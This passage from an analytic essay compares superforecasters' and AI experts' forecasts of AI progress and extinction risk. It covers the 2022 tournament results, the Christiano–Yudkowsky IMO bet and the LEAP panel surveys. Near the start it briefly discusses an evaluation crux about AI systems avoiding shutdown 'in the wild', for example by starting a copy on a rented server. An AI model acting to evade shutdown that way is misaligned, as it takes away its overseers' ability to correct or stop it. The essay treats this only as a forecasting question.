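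The wording is also open to dispute. Avoiding shutdown "in the wild" could mean starting a spare copy on a rented server or breaking into heavily protected data centers, which is much harder. Evaluators might find only one or two of the abilities, or find all three only in simplified tests. Either result could change people's minds without formally answering the question.

Another crux was whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or lower by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance and the skeptics 5%. The concerned group said such a fall would make them much less worried, and the skeptics said it would make them slightly less worried. Investment has instead grown greatly, so a fall that large now looks less likely. That should raise the concerned group's estimates a little, which would widen the gap in percentage points.

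At least seven of the other questions can't have answers yet, because they depend on polls, surveys or measurements in 2030. One is the skeptics' most informative question, which requires a new survey of superforecasters that year.

People may also react to these events differently than they predicted. The concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet three of them said they lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public had responded to AI.

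## What forecasts that have come due show

Nobody can score forecasts about extinction by 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts that have since come due. If one group had been clearly more accurate on those, the other might have reason to move toward its view. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts have been about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

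### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

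Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change would also put the chance of extinction at zero, and it would score well for as long as humanity survived. A good average score on questions like these is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would foresee a sudden catastrophe.

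The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts' better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress.

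### What the AI results are worth as evidence

The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. In July 2025, AI systems achieved the last result, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading math contest for high school students. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

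| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gold at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The experts did better on all four, but they were surprised too. They gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

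The results of earlier contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, also surprised both kinds of forecaster. In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher. Accounts differ on which group did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says superforecasters from the company Hypermind missed by the widest margins. The second account is more specific because it compares named groups, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that superforecasters always do worse on AI.

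The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, a difference of 1.9 doublings. The two groups' odds of extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of 8.1, or 3 doublings. The Olympiad result does not by itself justify multiplying the superforecasters' odds of extinction by 3.7, which would raise their probability from 0.38% to 1.4% and close nearly two thirds of the gap in log-odds.

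But if the superforecasters did the same with the other three results, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would take their forecast to 20%. They would then be far more worried than the experts whose success had persuaded them.

The four results shouldn't be treated as independent, because they all depend on how quickly language models improve. Anyone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong. A more basic mistake is to apply the ratios directly to the probability of extinction. A ratio of 3.7 is evidence about which group understood AI progress better. To change an estimate of extinction, we need to know how much more likely an Olympiad gold is in a world where AI will kill everyone than in a world where it won't. A superforecaster could admit being badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still think that people will keep very capable AI under control.

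The survey after the tournament suggests how much news about capabilities could change forecasts. When superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labor had arrived by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was still only 1%. An Olympiad medal is much weaker evidence of rapid progress, so it should probably have moved them less. The same assumption also made the experts more worried. If progress is faster than both groups expected, both should raise their estimates, and much of the gap between them will remain.

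An onlooker might still want to trust the experts more. If the onlooker had initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right, averaging 3% and 0.38% would have given about 1.7%. After the Olympiad, the experts would get 79% of the weight, and the estimate would rise to 2.4%. This calculation favors the experts by assuming that whichever group is right about mathematics contests is also right about extinction. Even so, averaging could never raise the estimate above the experts' 3%, however often they forecast better than the other group.

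If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters' forecast would have been better by a factor of only $0.977/0.914\approx1.07$, about a tenth of a doubling. It would take about 20 results like that to make up for their loss on the Olympiad. People who give low probabilities usually gain a little when the event doesn't happen and lose a lot when it does, so a short record can make them look better or worse than they are.

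### Whether the accurate forecasters were more worried

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A strong correlation for AI risk, in either direction, would have been more direct evidence about whom to believe.

This weakens one of the arguments for the lower estimates. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Their estimates would be more persuasive if those who were best at predicting events had also given lower ones.

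A correlation near zero isn't strong evidence that skill and worry are unrelated, though. The scores come from only 38 questions, many with outcomes that nearly everyone expected, so luck may account for much of the difference between participants' scores. The scores also combine very different subjects, so someone with excellent judgment about AI could lose points by misjudging the price of hydrogen.

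More forecasts will come due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

Most of the forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative. The two groups' median odds of human extinction from AI by that date differ by a factor of about 200, but both are tiny. If humanity survives, as both groups overwhelmingly expect, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only 1.0002 times as high as the other group did.

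### A forecast with the credit agreed in advance

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about the Olympiad, but they discussed what the result would show before they knew it. In November 2021, during a debate about how AI would develop, they compared their estimates of the probability that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his estimate at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. They later fixed Yudkowsky's at 16%.

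They measured the credit in bits, or doublings. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that result twice the probability that Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would have been slightly closer:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx0.13$$

Yudkowsky would get one bit for a gold medal, and Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit otherwise. A silver or bronze medal wouldn't count for either of them, because Christiano thought those were much more likely.

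Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. But he thought he would learn little from the result about deeper questions, such as whether progress is usually gradual in fields where many people are competing. The two forecasters had looked for forecasts that would test those questions and hadn't found one they disagreed about.

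In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky earned his bit. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the president of the IMO confirmed DeepMind's score, while three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers. A comment under Christiano's post says the prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

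It is less clear how much the medal revealed about what AI could do. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the problems that year were unusually uneven in difficulty. Five were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was so hard that neither system solved it. DeepMind had already announced in May that one of its systems had solved a problem slightly harder than any of the five.

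Christiano had written in the comments that, with four Olympiads to choose from, one would probably suit a machine, and that this accounted for most of his 8%. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and said in advance that he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to do so.

On the other hand, the result was more impressive because the winning systems were language models working without outside tools. OpenAI said its model wasn't built for the Olympiad. In 2022, several readers had imagined a specialized program that would solve geometry and algebra problems by brute force. A win by language models is more relevant to AI in general, but the agreed credit was the same for either kind of system.

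Readers also argued about how much one bit should affect a person's trust in each forecaster. Christiano first wrote that a person who had given the two of them equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. One reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more reasonable, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that doubling the weight was unreasonable as general advice. The forecasts compared a few hours of thought by each of them, not their whole understanding of AI. The same discount should apply to the tournament, where participants had dozens of other questions to answer.

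Forecasters who agree about how quickly AI will learn mathematics can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Christiano's 8% for the Olympiad was almost the same as the tournament experts' 8.6%, but his p(doom) is usually given as 46%, while the experts' median for extinction was 3%. Some of the difference is because his figure isn't limited to extinction.

By the time the result came in, one reader had lost track of which views of AI had led to the two forecasts. The forecasters had agreed on how to assign credit, so it was easy to see who had won. The result would have been more useful for settling their larger disagreement if they had also been able to agree on what a gold medal would show about the danger of AI.

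### What the expert panel has found since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, LEAP, allows comparisons over time because it surveys the same panel every month. It began in June 2025 and will run for three years. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing.

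In the first three surveys, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts about AI progress were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

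The experts disagreed more among themselves. At least a quarter of them gave a chance of 81% or higher that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Their professions explained little of this disagreement. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts with one another, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance.

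#### The question about scenarios

The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario for AI progress best matched what had happened. The answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, became the panel's best-known early result, but they were misread as the chances of each scenario. A reader pointed out that a predicted share of a vote isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

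Two panelists could both answer 30% for the rapid scenario but expect different things. One might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid. The other might think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will.

In November 2025 the institute corrected its wording to describe the average expert's 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. This also matters for estimates of catastrophe. The 2026 survey asked separately for the risk under slow and rapid progress, and those answers can't be validly combined into a single p(doom) by using the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

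Another objection was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute had told panelists to choose the closest match, so someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". But a "slow" answer could then mean anything from almost no progress to a great deal.

### Whether people have changed their estimates of risk

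The panel has answered one question twice, nine months apart. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for people who answered both times:

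| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by a little over half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Unlike most of the narrowing in the 2022 tournament, this came from superforecasters moving toward experts. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

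The two groups now also agree about when very capable AI will arrive. Both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. (Here the forecasters estimated the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids the problem with the scenarios.) In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI about 14 years later than the experts did. The people and the definition are different now, so we can't attribute the whole shift to forecasters changing their minds, but it fits the other evidence that superforecasters have become more impressed by AI.

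They may still be underestimating it in the short term, along with everyone else. When the 2026 survey began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

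None of these questions is about danger, so superforecasters could have come to share the experts' view of how powerful AI will be while remaining less worried about what it will do. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The panel's next survey did ask about danger, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, and the lower one is close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. The difference between the two groups of experts doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel recruited different and probably more typical experts, while many of those in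 the tournament had ties to effective altruism.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. In their explanations, some panelists expected smaller disasters to make governments act before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that governments would act in time.

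The best available evidence is that superforecasters have moved toward experts on how much AI will change the world, but nobody knows whether they have also moved on extinction. The institute's summary gives catastrophe estimates only for experts, and the institute doesn't seem to have published new risk estimates from the tournament's participants, apart from the handful it contacted in May 2023, most of whom hadn't changed their minds. The most direct test would be to ask all the participants the 2022 questions again, with the same wording, and compare each person's two answers.
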